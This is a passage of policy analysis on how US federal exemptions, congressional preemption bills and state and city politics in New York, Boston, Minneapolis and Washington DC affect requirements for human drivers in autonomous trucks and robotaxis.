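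The new data came from Aurora's first three months under the waiver. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarized Aurora's application, which reported that 34 trucks had driven over 500,000 miles with no beacon malfunctions and no collisions while stopped with the beacons on. Mileage is a poor measure of the beacons' safety because they are used only when a truck is stopped, and they were on for slightly less than ten hours in total. By the formula used earlier for California's truck testing, ten hours without a crash rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one crash every 3.3 hours.

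The same figures are a good argument for the exemption. Driving 500,000 miles at 50 miles an hour takes 10,000 hours. If drivers were aboard only to place triangles, Aurora would have paid about $250,000 in wages for ten hours of roadside warning. Triangles can blow over, and a driver may take ten minutes to place them, while a beacon can start flashing at once. A larger fleet would produce better evidence. Aurora expects to run thousands of trucks within five years, and 3,000 trucks stopping as often as the first 34 would use their beacons for about 3,500 hours a year. FMCSA would still need comparable records for trucks with triangles to interpret the beacon data.

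Neither the waivers nor the exemption directly overrides a state's requirement for a safety driver. While a waiver lasts, states may not enforce conflicting rules against interstate trucks that use it. But a state could probably still require a safety driver, because a truck with a person in the cab can use the beacons too. A bill in Congress would make permission to use the beacons permanent.

### Cars with no place for a driver

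Cars face the equivalent problem under NHTSA's vehicle safety standards. A manufacturer whose design cannot meet them may apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the agency's regulations. NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and then decides. One ground for an exemption is that the standards would keep a vehicle off the market even though it is at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption on that ground lets the manufacturer deploy at most 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months and lasts up to two years unless NHTSA renews it.

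Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, needed an exemption because its vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. It had earlier certified the vehicle as complying with federal safety standards, which led NHTSA to investigate. The agency closed the investigation in 2025 when it exempted the vehicles for demonstrations, and Zoox had to remove or cover its claims of full compliance, according to Just Auto. NHTSA also barred the company from charging for rides.

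On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that Zoox could start charging for rides. The exemption covers eight standards, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). Those for windshield wipers, defrosting and rear visibility exist largely to help a driver see out, so they protect hardly anyone when a car has no driver. Others, for window glass and crash protection, matter to passengers whether or not there is a driver, so NHTSA had more reason to look closely at what Zoox offered instead.

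The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). But NHTSA wrote in its ruling that it had no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human, and no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*). It could compare Zoox's brakes with ordinary brakes, but it had no standard for comparing Zoox's software with a licensed driver. Federal standards could ignore the driver's skill as long as states tested it, but when software replaces the driver, possibly neither government tests the software.

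NHTSA dealt with part of this gap through conditions. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it must report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures. That control could prove useful, since Zoox had recently recalled its software over how the vehicles handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Oddly, Zoox's much larger competitor Waymo avoids these federal conditions, because its current cars keep their conventional controls and need no such exemption.

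The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year barely restricts Zoox for now, because its demonstration fleet had only 105. It should become more restrictive if the service succeeds, much as a fixed supervision ratio does when software improves. NHTSA already plans to simplify Part 555 applications and to let vehicles built before an exemption qualify for commercial use.

The exemption also limits what states can do later. If California's Department of Motor Vehicles used its new power to order a test driver back into a Zoox, that person would have no steering wheel or pedals. The department could still shrink the fleet or take it off the road, but it would have lost the intermediate option of keeping the cars running with a human able to take over.

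### The proposal on brake pedals

In June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed changing the brake standard itself to drop the brake-pedal requirement. This was still a proposal at the end of July, when Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) described the loss of the pedal as a change that "could be next".

A final rule would remove limits on manufacturers as well as paperwork. An exemption has an end date, a cap on the number of vehicles and conditions that NHTSA can tighten. A car that met the revised standard would not need an exemption from it, so those limits would not apply under that standard. Zoox would still need exemptions from the other seven standards. If NHTSA rewrote those too, it would lose the basis for its Operational Authorizations unless it put something similar in a separate rule. The department's September 2026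 strategy also includes regulations for driverless trucks and federal safety standards, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

### What exemptions do to a rule

The triangle rule is still in force, and a human truck driver who ignores it breaks the law. But it no longer binds the companies running driverless trucks, so it fails the second condition for survival, that a requirement bind commercial operation. Nobody adopted the rule to keep a person watching the automation, and requiring a driver in every cab just to set out three triangles would be very expensive. The rule's failure therefore isn't strong evidence about what happens to rules meant to require a human.

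But a driver at the roadside can also put out a small fire, check on someone in another vehicle or tell the police what the truck is carrying. The rule mentioned none of these tasks, so FMCSA had to compare the beacon only with the triangle. When a rule requires a human only because of how it was drafted, an agency can remove the requirement without considering what else the human does.

Exemptions are also harder to end than to renew. Once a company has built a fleet around one, ending it idles the trucks, and the regulator has to justify the loss. Under the waiver's terms, FMCSA would end it for any company whose operation became less safe than before. To show that, the agency would need to know how safe trucks were with triangles. It didn't have that baseline when it granted the waivers, and until it gets one, it will have trouble proving that beacons are worse.

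## Bills in Congress to override state human-driver laws

An exemption from a federal rule does not help a company if state law requires its trucks to carry a driver. Congress could remove that obstacle nationwide with one statute preempting state law. The statute would end existing state human-in-the-loop requirements, even if their legislatures wanted to keep them, and would stop other states from enacting new ones.

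Companies may care more about stopping new human-driver laws than about ending old ones. About 35 states already allow testing or deployment of automated trucks, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from the office of Rep. Vince Fong. But in California and Colorado, only a governor's veto stopped bills that required a driver on board, and a later governor could sign similar bills. Congress has considered preemption bills since 2017 and enacted none.

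### The bills of 2017

The House passed its first SELF DRIVE Act in 2017. Representative Robert Latta of Ohio brought it up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act*). In Robohub's *The senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* (2017), Bryant Walker Smith called the House bill's preemption language modest and praised a clause that tried to preserve the states' usual role.

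The Senate's version, as amended in committee, went much further. It would have barred any state rule on the "design, construction, or performance" of an automated vehicle in nine subject areas, including the vehicle's capabilities and how it accounts for traffic law. Smith warned that, on a plain reading, the bill would have stopped states from penalizing an automated car for speeding or cancelling an unsafe one's registration. A state rule requiring a human driver would have been at least as likely to be overridden.

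The full Senate never voted on its bill, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. Some Democratic senators thought the safety provisions were too weak, and trial lawyers wanted a guarantee that injured passengers could go to court. Disagreement over how to divide authority between the federal government and the states was another obstacle. Both bills left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters had wanted, but Congress has since made the most progress on trucks.

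### A truck bill and a car bill

In July 2025 a California Republican proposed the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (Fong, 2025) to override state human-driver laws for trucks. The bill's stated purpose is to clarify "the preemption of State laws requiring a human occupant". Its operative clause provides that a Level 4 or Level 5 truck "may be operated in interstate commerce without" a human driver, on board or remote, but no sentence expressly forbids states from enforcing contrary laws. A court would probably find a conflict anyway, given the bill's title.

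The permission covers only drivers. The bill defines remote assistance separately and does not say that trucks may run without it, so a state could argue that it may still require remote assistants. The bill would also have prohibited federal regulations that "unduly" burden companies running automated trucks, making it harder for the Department of Transportation to add its own requirements for human involvement.

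In February 2026, Latta introduced a separate bill for cars. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Latta, 2026) would require every manufacturer to develop a safety case showing that its automated system does not present an unreasonable risk. Once the manufacturer had a safety case, a state could not prohibit the manufacturer "in whole or in part" from making or selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer would have to show the safety case to federal regulators only on request, so a state could lose its power to ban a vehicle because of a safety case that no official had read.

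It is unclear whether the bill would end state requirements for a human driver. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, by the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy institute, describes the bill as preempting state rules that prohibit deployment. But the bill's clause covers making and selling vehicles, and a state law requiring a licensed person in the car doesn't stop anyone from selling it. A company could argue that such a law is a partial prohibition, since a car without a driver's seat could never comply.

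Driverless cars would become easier to build, because federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a vehicle designed only for driverless operation. The condition is that a passenger could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. This is a weak human requirement, because the passenger has no training and no duty to watch the road. Vehicles that carry only goods would be exempt from it.

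The bill would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to report the more serious crashes. States would instead get the data from a federal repository, under federal confidentiality rules. A state that wanted to justify requiring a safety driver would depend on the federal government for much of its evidence. An earlier draft would also have affected safety drivers by letting the department allow companies to carry members of the public in limited commercial operations as part of testing, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). California does not allow fares during testing.

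### How the BUILD America 250 Act would override a state

The preemption proposal that has advanced furthest in the current Congress is part of a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) approved the bill in May by 62 votes to 2. One member of each party, Jerrold Nadler and Scott Perry, voted against it. The margin is weak evidence of members' views on automated trucks, because they were voting on a five-year, $580 billion package for roads, bridges, transit and rail. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, noted that the bill was the first of its kind to include a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles.

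Fong's office announced that his proposals had passed, including a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's bill is more cautious and would not automatically override any state rule. The preemption section of *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act* amends an existing law, 49 U.S.C. 31141, to make sure it covers automated commercial vehicles.

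Section 31141 lets the Transportation Secretary, acting through FMCSA, declare a state rule on commercial vehicle safety preempted. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* sets out what the agency must find. The state rule must be "additional to or more stringent than" a federal regulation, and at least one of these must also be true:

- the rule has no safety benefit
- the rule is incompatible with the federal regulation
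- the rule would place an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

A state law like California's vetoed requirement for a safety driver in every heavy automated truck would easily count as more stringent than a federal rule that let most of those trucks run with no one on board. FMCSA would struggle to show that the state law had no safety benefit, since an attentive safety driver can prevent a crash. Whether the two rules were incompatible would be debatable, because a company could obey both by putting a driver in the cab.

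The burden on commerce would probably be the agency's best ground. A driverless truck would have to stop at the border to pick up a driver and stop again to let the driver out. At 60 miles an hour and the illustrative wage of $25 an hour used earlier, a 300-mile crossing would cost $125 in wages, plus the cost of the two stops and the driver's trip home. The agency would still have to show that this burden was unreasonable given the safety gained.

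FMCSA has rarely used this power. Its most prominent decision, in 2018, preempted California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed that decision and deferred to the agency's interpretation of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. That doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

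Judges must now decide for themselves what section 31141 means. They may still give FMCSA some latitude on facts, such as the cost of stopping at a border, but not on the meaning of "incompatible". They would also have to decide whether a law passed largely to save drivers' jobs is a law on vehicle safety. If it isn't, section 31141 does not apply to it. The jobs argument could therefore help a human-driver requirement survive in court, even though it makes the requirement harder to justify as a safety measure.

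The section also gives companies no right to sue a state themselves, so Aurora, for example, could not use it to challenge a driver requirement unless FMCSA took up the matter. The section's effect on state laws could therefore change from one president to the next, even if its wording stayed the same.

### The people the bill would require

Besides threatening existing human requirements, the BUILD America 250 Act would create new ones. It would require a human operator aboard any automated commercial vehicle that carries hazardous materials that need a warning placard, or that mainly carries minors, such as a school bus. Trucking Dive reported that the Secretary could add other operations to the list. The bill would also require a person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 truck, which drives itself but relies on someone to take over when prompted.

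The bill would require remote staff who do any of the driving to be qualified and licensed to operate commercial vehicles. Time they spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on working hours. Remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers would have to be in the United States. The location rule would not affect Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, because the bill excludes most robotaxis.

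The three bills compare as follows:

| Bill | Vehicles | Effect on a state's human-driver law | People the bill would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMERICA DRIVES Act (2025) | Level 4 and 5 commercial vehicles | Lets them run between states with no driver | None |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Vehicles with an automated driving system, chiefly cars | Ends state bans on making and selling them, with an unclear effect on driver rules | None in Level 4 and 5 vehicles, though any passenger must be able to order a stop |
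| BUILD America 250 Act (2026) | Level 3 to 5 commercial vehicles | Lets FMCSA override it after making findings | A person aboard for hazardous cargo, minors and Level 3, and licensed remote staff in the United States |

Companies accepted these duties without much complaint. Aurora and Kodiak praised the committee's bill, and the law firm Covington (2026) found that industry had largely supported it. The cost hypothesis would predict this. The first driverless trucking companies don't expect to make their money from school buses or hazardous cargo, and the remote duties cost little if one person can handle many trucks. The limit on working hours changes how many people share the shifts, but not how many hours a company pays for.

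The number of vehicles each remote person supervises could change that. The bill would create an 18-member committee, with seats for labor, industry, insurers and safety groups, to advise the department on further rules. One of its topics is how many vehicles a remote person "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety". Under the earlier wage model, a low limit would cost companies far more than a high one. The bill doesn't set a limit, which postpones the decision that companies would have the most reason to fight.

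The bill would also require each manufacturer to make a safety case that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley fairly objected that if the case is sound, requiring a person aboard to drive school buses and hazardous cargo might make those trips more dangerous. But that would depend on the person replacing the automation, and the bill would let the two work together. Children who are ill or being bullied on a bus also need an adult aboard.

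### Representative García's amendment

Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, tried to extend the onboard requirement to public transit and motorcoaches. *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (García, 2026) would have required a human operator on board any automated vehicle designed for more than eight passengers for ten years after the act took effect. The president could then have extended the requirement by up to a year at a time, to a limit of fifteen years.

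That looks like a planned phase-out, but a second clause would have kept the requirement alive. When the fixed period ended, a licensed operator would still have been required at all times unless the federal bus testing facility found that people were not necessary for certain tasks. The amendment listed nine:

- taking control if the automated system fails
- keeping the vehicle secure
- managing fares
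- helping passengers on and off, especially those who are elderly, disabled or medically fragile
- communicating with dispatchers about delays and emergencies
- alerting the police to crimes or people in danger
- inspecting tires, lights, brakes, fluids and emergency equipment every day
- dealing with emergencies and unruly passengers on board
- making "ethical judgments based on intuition, philosophy, and moral values".

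On the most natural reading, the facility would have had to clear all nine tasks before a bus could run empty. Some would be easy, since machines already collect fares on many buses. The last would be nearly impossible, because no test of a bus can show that nobody needs to make a moral judgment aboard it. The requirement would therefore have been permanent in practice, unless Congress changed the law or the facility interpreted the moral-judgment task loosely.

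The list still had merit because García's amendment, unlike the warning-triangle rule, put the operator's other work into the law. A regulator would have had to consider the needs of a passenger in a wheelchair as well as the driving. The amendment also placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to remove the operator.

A smaller change in García's amendment would require the bill's onboard operator to be "properly qualified and licensed to operate the vehicle". This suggests that the committee's text did not explicitly require this of every onboard operator, although Sidley read the bill as requiring safety drivers to be licensed. The difference matters in an emergency, because an attendant who can't drive a school bus can't take over from its software.

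The amendment failed on a voice vote late in the evening, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*. A voice vote leaves no count, so the margin is unknown. García still voted for the whole bill. Employers gave his concern some support. The American Bus Association's *House Highway Bill Advances Out of Committee with Additional Motorcoach Improvements* reported that the group had already told the committee that policy on automated motorcoaches must reflect the realities of carrying passengers, not just freight.

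The same committee voted to require people on railroads. It adopted an amendment that included a two-person crew requirement for freight trains by 54 votes to 11, Roll Call reported, and a requirement for human track inspection by 35 to 31. Chairman Sam Graves objected that the first measure would cost Americans billions. These votes are some evidence against a simple cost hypothesis, since a second crew member on every train is expensive, but a committee's adoption of an amendment does not bind railroads.

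### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption mainly object to the "patchwork" of state laws. Fong said the patchwork was holding the country back while other nations put automated trucks into their supply chains. AVIA, the industry's association, told the committee that automated trucks would make fleets more efficient and "lower costs for shippers and consumers alike".

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for trucks than for robotaxis, because a truck driving from Dallas to Los Angeles must comply with the law of every state on its route, while a taxi in Phoenix is unaffected by the law in Boston. Even for trucks, Congress could end the patchwork by requiring a safety driver in every state, which the companies asking for uniformity do not want.

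The Department of Transportation also favors uniform rules, but it has not claimed the power to impose them. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards that would "inform a single national standard". On September 3 the department released *America Leads* (2026), its strategy for automated vehicles through fiscal year 2030. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no binding duties and keeps the existing division of authority between federal and state governments.

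Some of the rules planned in the strategy could still narrow what states may do. NHTSA is preparing a first notice on minimum standards for automated driving, which could eventually displace differing state standards. FMCSA is drafting changes to its regulations for automated trucks, which would give it a clearer federal rule for judging whether a state's requirement is "more stringent" under section 31141. The department has also asked for comments on adapting its hazardous materials rules to automated transport. The House committee would require a person aboard when automated vehicles carry such materials.

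States and cities base their reply on experience. Eno argued that cities where the vehicles already operate should help shape federal policy, because problems with police and fire crews became known there first. NHTSA warned developers in July 2026, only after San Francisco had complained about blocked emergency vehicles for years. This is a strong argument against overriding local rules early, when a national regulator may not yet know what to regulate, but a weaker one against a national rule that keeps what the cities have learned.

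Safety groups and drivers object to what would replace the state rules. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said NHTSA's consortium should not replace binding federal requirements. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association called it "very troubling" that manufacturers could certify their own technology under the House committee's bill. Both have a point about timing, because the department would have two years to write the truck standard and could start using its clarified power against state laws in the meantime.

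If Congress overrides state human-driver laws, unions will no longer be able to win them where they have the most influence, such as in California's legislature. In response to unions, the highway bill would provide training grants for professional drivers and mechanics. These grants may help drivers find other work, but they would not preserve the jobs that state laws might have protected.

### After the November elections

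Divided committee jurisdiction has slowed these bills. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee oversees trucking operations, while the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees vehicle safety. Energy and Commerce had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act by June 2026, so the highway bill went forward without it. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on a bill for both cars and trucks. Eno judged in the summer that a vote before the midterm elections was unlikely, because neither party had settled its position on lost jobs or on overriding the states.

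The full House has not voted on the BUILD America 250 Act. After the elections, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that a vote was unlikely in the fewer than twenty working days left in this Congress. Democrats take control of the House in January, and up to a third of the committee's seats may change hands. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee, voted for the bill in May and wants to use it as the starting point for negotiations in 2027. Davis, who writes for the campaign group Transportation for America, would rather start again, for reasons related to road spending, not automation.

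Federal highway programs were due to expire on September 30, 2026, a deadline that was supposed to force a decision. By July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's Environment and Public Works Committee, was planning a short extension, according to *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap* (Ogozalek, 2026). *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026) reported that Congress then extended the programs to December 11. Another extension would continue highway funding without settling whether to override state human-driver laws. Any of the three bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

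## New York, Boston and Washington, DC: resistance to driverless cars

A federal law overriding state rules on self-driving cars would matter most on the East Coast, where New York, Massachusetts and Washington, DC still require a person in every vehicle. Attempts to change that requirement failed in New York and Washington in 2026, and Boston's city council has considered a human-in-the-loop requirement stricter than the state's. None of these places has a commercial driverless service, so their record mainly shows who is able to block driverless cars.

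### New York's hand on the wheel

New York's traffic law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the vehicle is moving. Like the federal rule on warning triangles, it in effect requires a human without mentioning automation. In 2017 the legislature created an exception for testing self-driving cars with a licensed driver aboard. Each test vehicle must have at least $5 million of liability coverage, according to IIHS.

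Governor Kathy Hochul tried to open New York State further to driverless cars in her January 2026 budget. Her plan would have let companies run pilot services with no human operator in the vehicle, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). It excluded New York City and let other cities choose whether to take part. Each company selected would have paid $1 million.

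Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19, before either house of the legislature had responded to it. Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) quotes her spokesperson as saying that "the support was not there". It isn't clear who changed her mind. Assembly Member Karines Reyes, who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis, said in Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) that she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss the plan. But Hochul needed legislators' votes for a contested change to car insurance law, so she probably didn't want to lose their goodwill over robotaxis.

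Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026) reported that transit workers and ride-hail drivers had objected to the plan. The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organization that Uber supports, also backs a statewide ban. Its members' incomes are at stake, but Uber also had a reason to welcome the delay, since Waymo is a competitor. So there was commercial pressure both for and against New York's human requirement.

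State lobbying filings suggest that Waymo had barely begun to lobby. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reported that Waymo spent $1.1 million from January to June, while Uber and a group it funded spent $13.8 million, mostly on lobbying for changes to car insurance. Hochul and the legislature approved most of those changes. At the earlier illustrative wage of $25 an hour, Waymo's $1.1 million would have paid for onboard drivers in about 15 of its 3,000 cars, running 16 hours a day over the same six months.

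Waymo has since started a broader campaign. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a new group that Waymo funds and advises. The group's advisory board includes a former speaker of the city council and Mark Schroeder, a former head of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, who said he knew how to talk to the unions.

The campaign has some good arguments. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York said that human drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs, which a robotaxi would not do. A business group from central New York argued that the cars could fill gaps in transport where people live far apart. Waymo says that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers. If so, keeping them out results in more injuries, though opponents can point to the Waymo cars in Austin that repeatedly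 failed to stop for school buses.

New York City let its pilot of eight Waymo cars, all with drivers, expire on March 31, 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not appear eager to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). As of September, no company had approval for driverless service anywhere in the state, and no change had been reported by early December.

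Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credited the taxi lobby, the unions and the mayor with the defeat. Their task was easier than that of California's Teamsters because the law already favored them. They only had to stop a proposal, which they did before the legislature voted.

### Boston's proposed safety operator

Massachusetts also allows only testing, with a licensed driver in the car. Competing bills in the state legislature had not changed that by July 2026. A proposed Boston ordinance would bar self-driving cars until the city had studied their effect on ride-hail drivers' jobs and set up a permit system. Even then, each car would need a human safety operator inside who could intervene, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

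An advisory board would recommend whether to allow the cars. Reason (2025) reported that the board would have to include representatives of the App Drivers Union, the Teamsters and two other labor organizations. The mayor could then create permits, but each would have to require the operator. Boston would therefore still require a person in each car even if the study found that the cars were safer than human drivers.

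If adopted, the ordinance would formally meet all three conditions for survival, since it would be in force, cover commercial service and require someone able to change the outcome. But there might be no commercial service for it to apply to, because a company would have to pay for both the automation and a driver, while competitors without automation would pay only for the driver.

City officials also cited street conditions. At a July 2025 hearing, Boston's transport chief, Franklin-Hodge, said that Waymo had not shown it could "operate in a place like Boston", as quoted in GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). He noted that more than 40% of the state's 91 million ride-hail trips started in the city. Difficult streets are a good reason to require local testing with a safety driver, but a weak reason for a requirement that would continue however well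 the tests went.

Concern about jobs better explains the permanent requirement. Teamsters Local 25 president Tom Mari called driverless vehicles a threat to safety and livelihoods, according to IMPO's *Teamsters, Labor United Against Waymo Demand Passage of Robotaxi Ordinance in Boston*. A Waymo spokesperson replied that Boston would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *Red Flags for Waymo in Boston* (2025) compared the ordinance to an 1865 British law requiring someone to walk ahead of each road locomotive with a red flag. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both rules require a worker for every vehicle regardless of its record.

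The ordinance had sponsors from both the progressive and moderate wings of the council, but in October 2025 councilors still expected more hearings before a full vote. If Massachusetts allowed driverless service and barred cities from regulating it, as Texas did, Boston could not require a human operator.

Minneapolis went further than Boston. Its council passed a bill requiring human "safety monitors" in self-driving cabs, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council failed to override him in October 2026 (Aued 2026, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*). Governors had already vetoed similar bills for trucks in California and Colorado. In all three places, supporters of a human requirement needed a new law and an executive blocked it, whereas in New York the companies needed the new law and failed to get it. Which side needs a new law seems to matter a great deal, though differences in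 union strength or street layout may matter too.

### A permit that Washington never issued

In Washington, DC, a human requirement has lasted because of agency inaction. A self-driving car there must have a test operator inside. The city's rules let a company ask to use a remote operator instead, according to IIHS, but the District Department of Transportation never produced the permit for driverless testing. In a letter introducing the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, the sponsor acknowledged that the department had been working on it "for years now". Council members also said they were waiting for a report from the department, according to City Journal, a magazine critical of the delay.

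The sponsor, Charles Allen, chaired the council's transportation committee. His bill gave the department 60 days to offer a driverless testing permit and 180 days to offer a commercial one. To apply for a commercial permit, a company would need at least 180 days and 250,000 miles of testing in the city. It would also need plans for dealing with emergency crews and for power or network failures, which would address the problems in San Francisco's blackout.

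Allen's bill also let the department reject a company whose cars posed a greater risk of injury or death than "a human driver of average competence". This is a more useful criterion than California's mileage stages, but the bill didn't say how to measure an average driver or how much evidence would be enough.

Under the bill, the company would be legally responsible as the driver and would have to give emergency crews a way to reach a support specialist while a car was operating. Otherwise, the bill would have replaced the person in the car mainly with limits and payments. A company could run up to 200 vehicles at first and could not start a paid ride-hailing network before 2028. It would pay $6 million for its first three-year permit, plus a tax of 15 cents a mile. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* compares the permit fee with the $5,500 in application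 fees for a human-driven ride-hail service. After the program's costs, half the money would go to public transit and half to education and retraining for ride-hail drivers.

### The hearing in July 2026

More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July. The companies generally supported the bill but objected to the cap, the tax and the wait for paid rides. Uber and Lyft also wanted explicit permission to mix self-driving cars with human drivers on their networks, which Waymo and Tesla thought unnecessary, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Uber was seeking this permission in Washington while a drivers' group it supported was fighting to keep robotaxis out of New York.

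Business and community groups wanted to remove the cap and the wait, and to charge per trip instead of per mile (Holland & Knight, 2026). Unions and ride-hail drivers opposed the bill, citing safety and the jobs of the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers.

Disabled residents disagreed about driverless cars. Some said the cars would improve their lives because human drivers refused to pick up passengers with guide dogs. Others feared that, without explicit requirements, robotaxis would be as inaccessible as existing ride-hail services. Both groups could be right, since removing the driver ends refusals over guide dogs but does not add a ramp for wheelchair users.

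The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supported the bill, asked for a cap of at least 600 vehicles in its *Testimony on Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*. It also wanted the tax to apply to every ride-hail trip, whether or not a human was driving. Allen's bill intended the tax both to reduce congestion and to compensate drivers. Taxing every trip makes sense for reducing congestion, because a human-driven car takes up just as much road as a driverless one, but it makes little sense to compensate drivers with a tax on their own trips.

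### What the driver's seat was worth

On November 10 Allen unveiled a revised bill, which Rogers (2026) analyzed in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. It cut the payments sharply and gave workers more legal power:

| Term | May 2026 bill | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Tax per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
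| Fleet cap | 200 per company, which the department could later raise | 200 per company and 800 citywide, which only a new law could raise |
| Share for public transit | Half | Half |
| Share for retraining drivers | Half | A quarter for three years, then none |
| Drivers' right to organize | Not included | Included |
| Remote operators | No ratio | City could set a supervision ratio, limit hours and require a driver's license |

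The payments were small compared with the wages at stake. Suppose that a company runs 200 cars for 16 hours a day at an average of 15 miles an hour. Spreading the permit costs over three years, the two versions work out as follows:

| Per company with 200 cars | May 2026 bill | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per year | $4.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Payments per vehicle-hour | $3.96 | $1.17 |
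| Payments as a share of a $25 wage | 16% | 5% |
| Maximum for retraining per year | $2.3 million | $0.34 million |

Those cars would run for about 1.17 million hours a year, equal to the hours of 584 full-time drivers. If every robotaxi hour replaced an hour of human driving, the May bill would have provided at most about $4,000 a year in retraining for each full-time job lost, and the revision about $590. A full-time driver earning $25 an hour makes $50,000 a year. Some robotaxi trips would be new ones, so fewer jobs might be lost, but the retraining money for each lost job would still fall well short of a driver's pay.

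The revision left the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles to decide how many vehicles each remote operator could handle, and that limit could have cost companies more than all the fees. Under the earlier wage model, a limit of three vehicles per person would cost about twice as much per vehicle-hour as the payments in the May bill.

The right to organize may also have been worth more to drivers than the retraining money. Independent contractors generally have no federal right to bargain collectively. Drivers who kept working could have used that right to press ride-hail companies for better pay, but it would have done less for drivers who lost their work to robotaxis.

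The revised bill would also have automatically approved applications for driverless testing permits and commercial operation if the transportation department missed its deadline. Inaction, which had kept a human in the car for years, would then have allowed companies to operate without one.

### The bill's defeat

On November 12, two days after Allen unveiled the revised bill, the transportation committee he chaired voted it down, according to Bash (2026), *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, described a debate over lost jobs and public safety.

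The bill's supporters had hoped to pass it before Mayor Muriel Bowser left office in January 2027. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported, without giving an amount, that Waymo had spent heavily on lobbying in the city. Washington mattered to the industry because cars running near Capitol Hill would help it win national support, as Axios noted in *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026).

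Council member Janeese Lewis George, the presumptive next mayor, wrote in October that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalize the vehicles was irresponsible, according to *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). She had said earlier that Waymo was not safe enough for the city. Better crash data could address her objection about safety but not the one about jobs.

A bill in Washington would have ended the requirement for a human driver in exchange for money, but it failed. The people who would lose their work had no direct say over the amount, and most of the money would have gone to other things. Opponents also lost little by rejecting the bill, because the existing rule still kept the cars from carrying passengers without a driver. In California's robotaxi market, the driver requirement ended before paid service began, so drivers had no similar requirement to bargain with.

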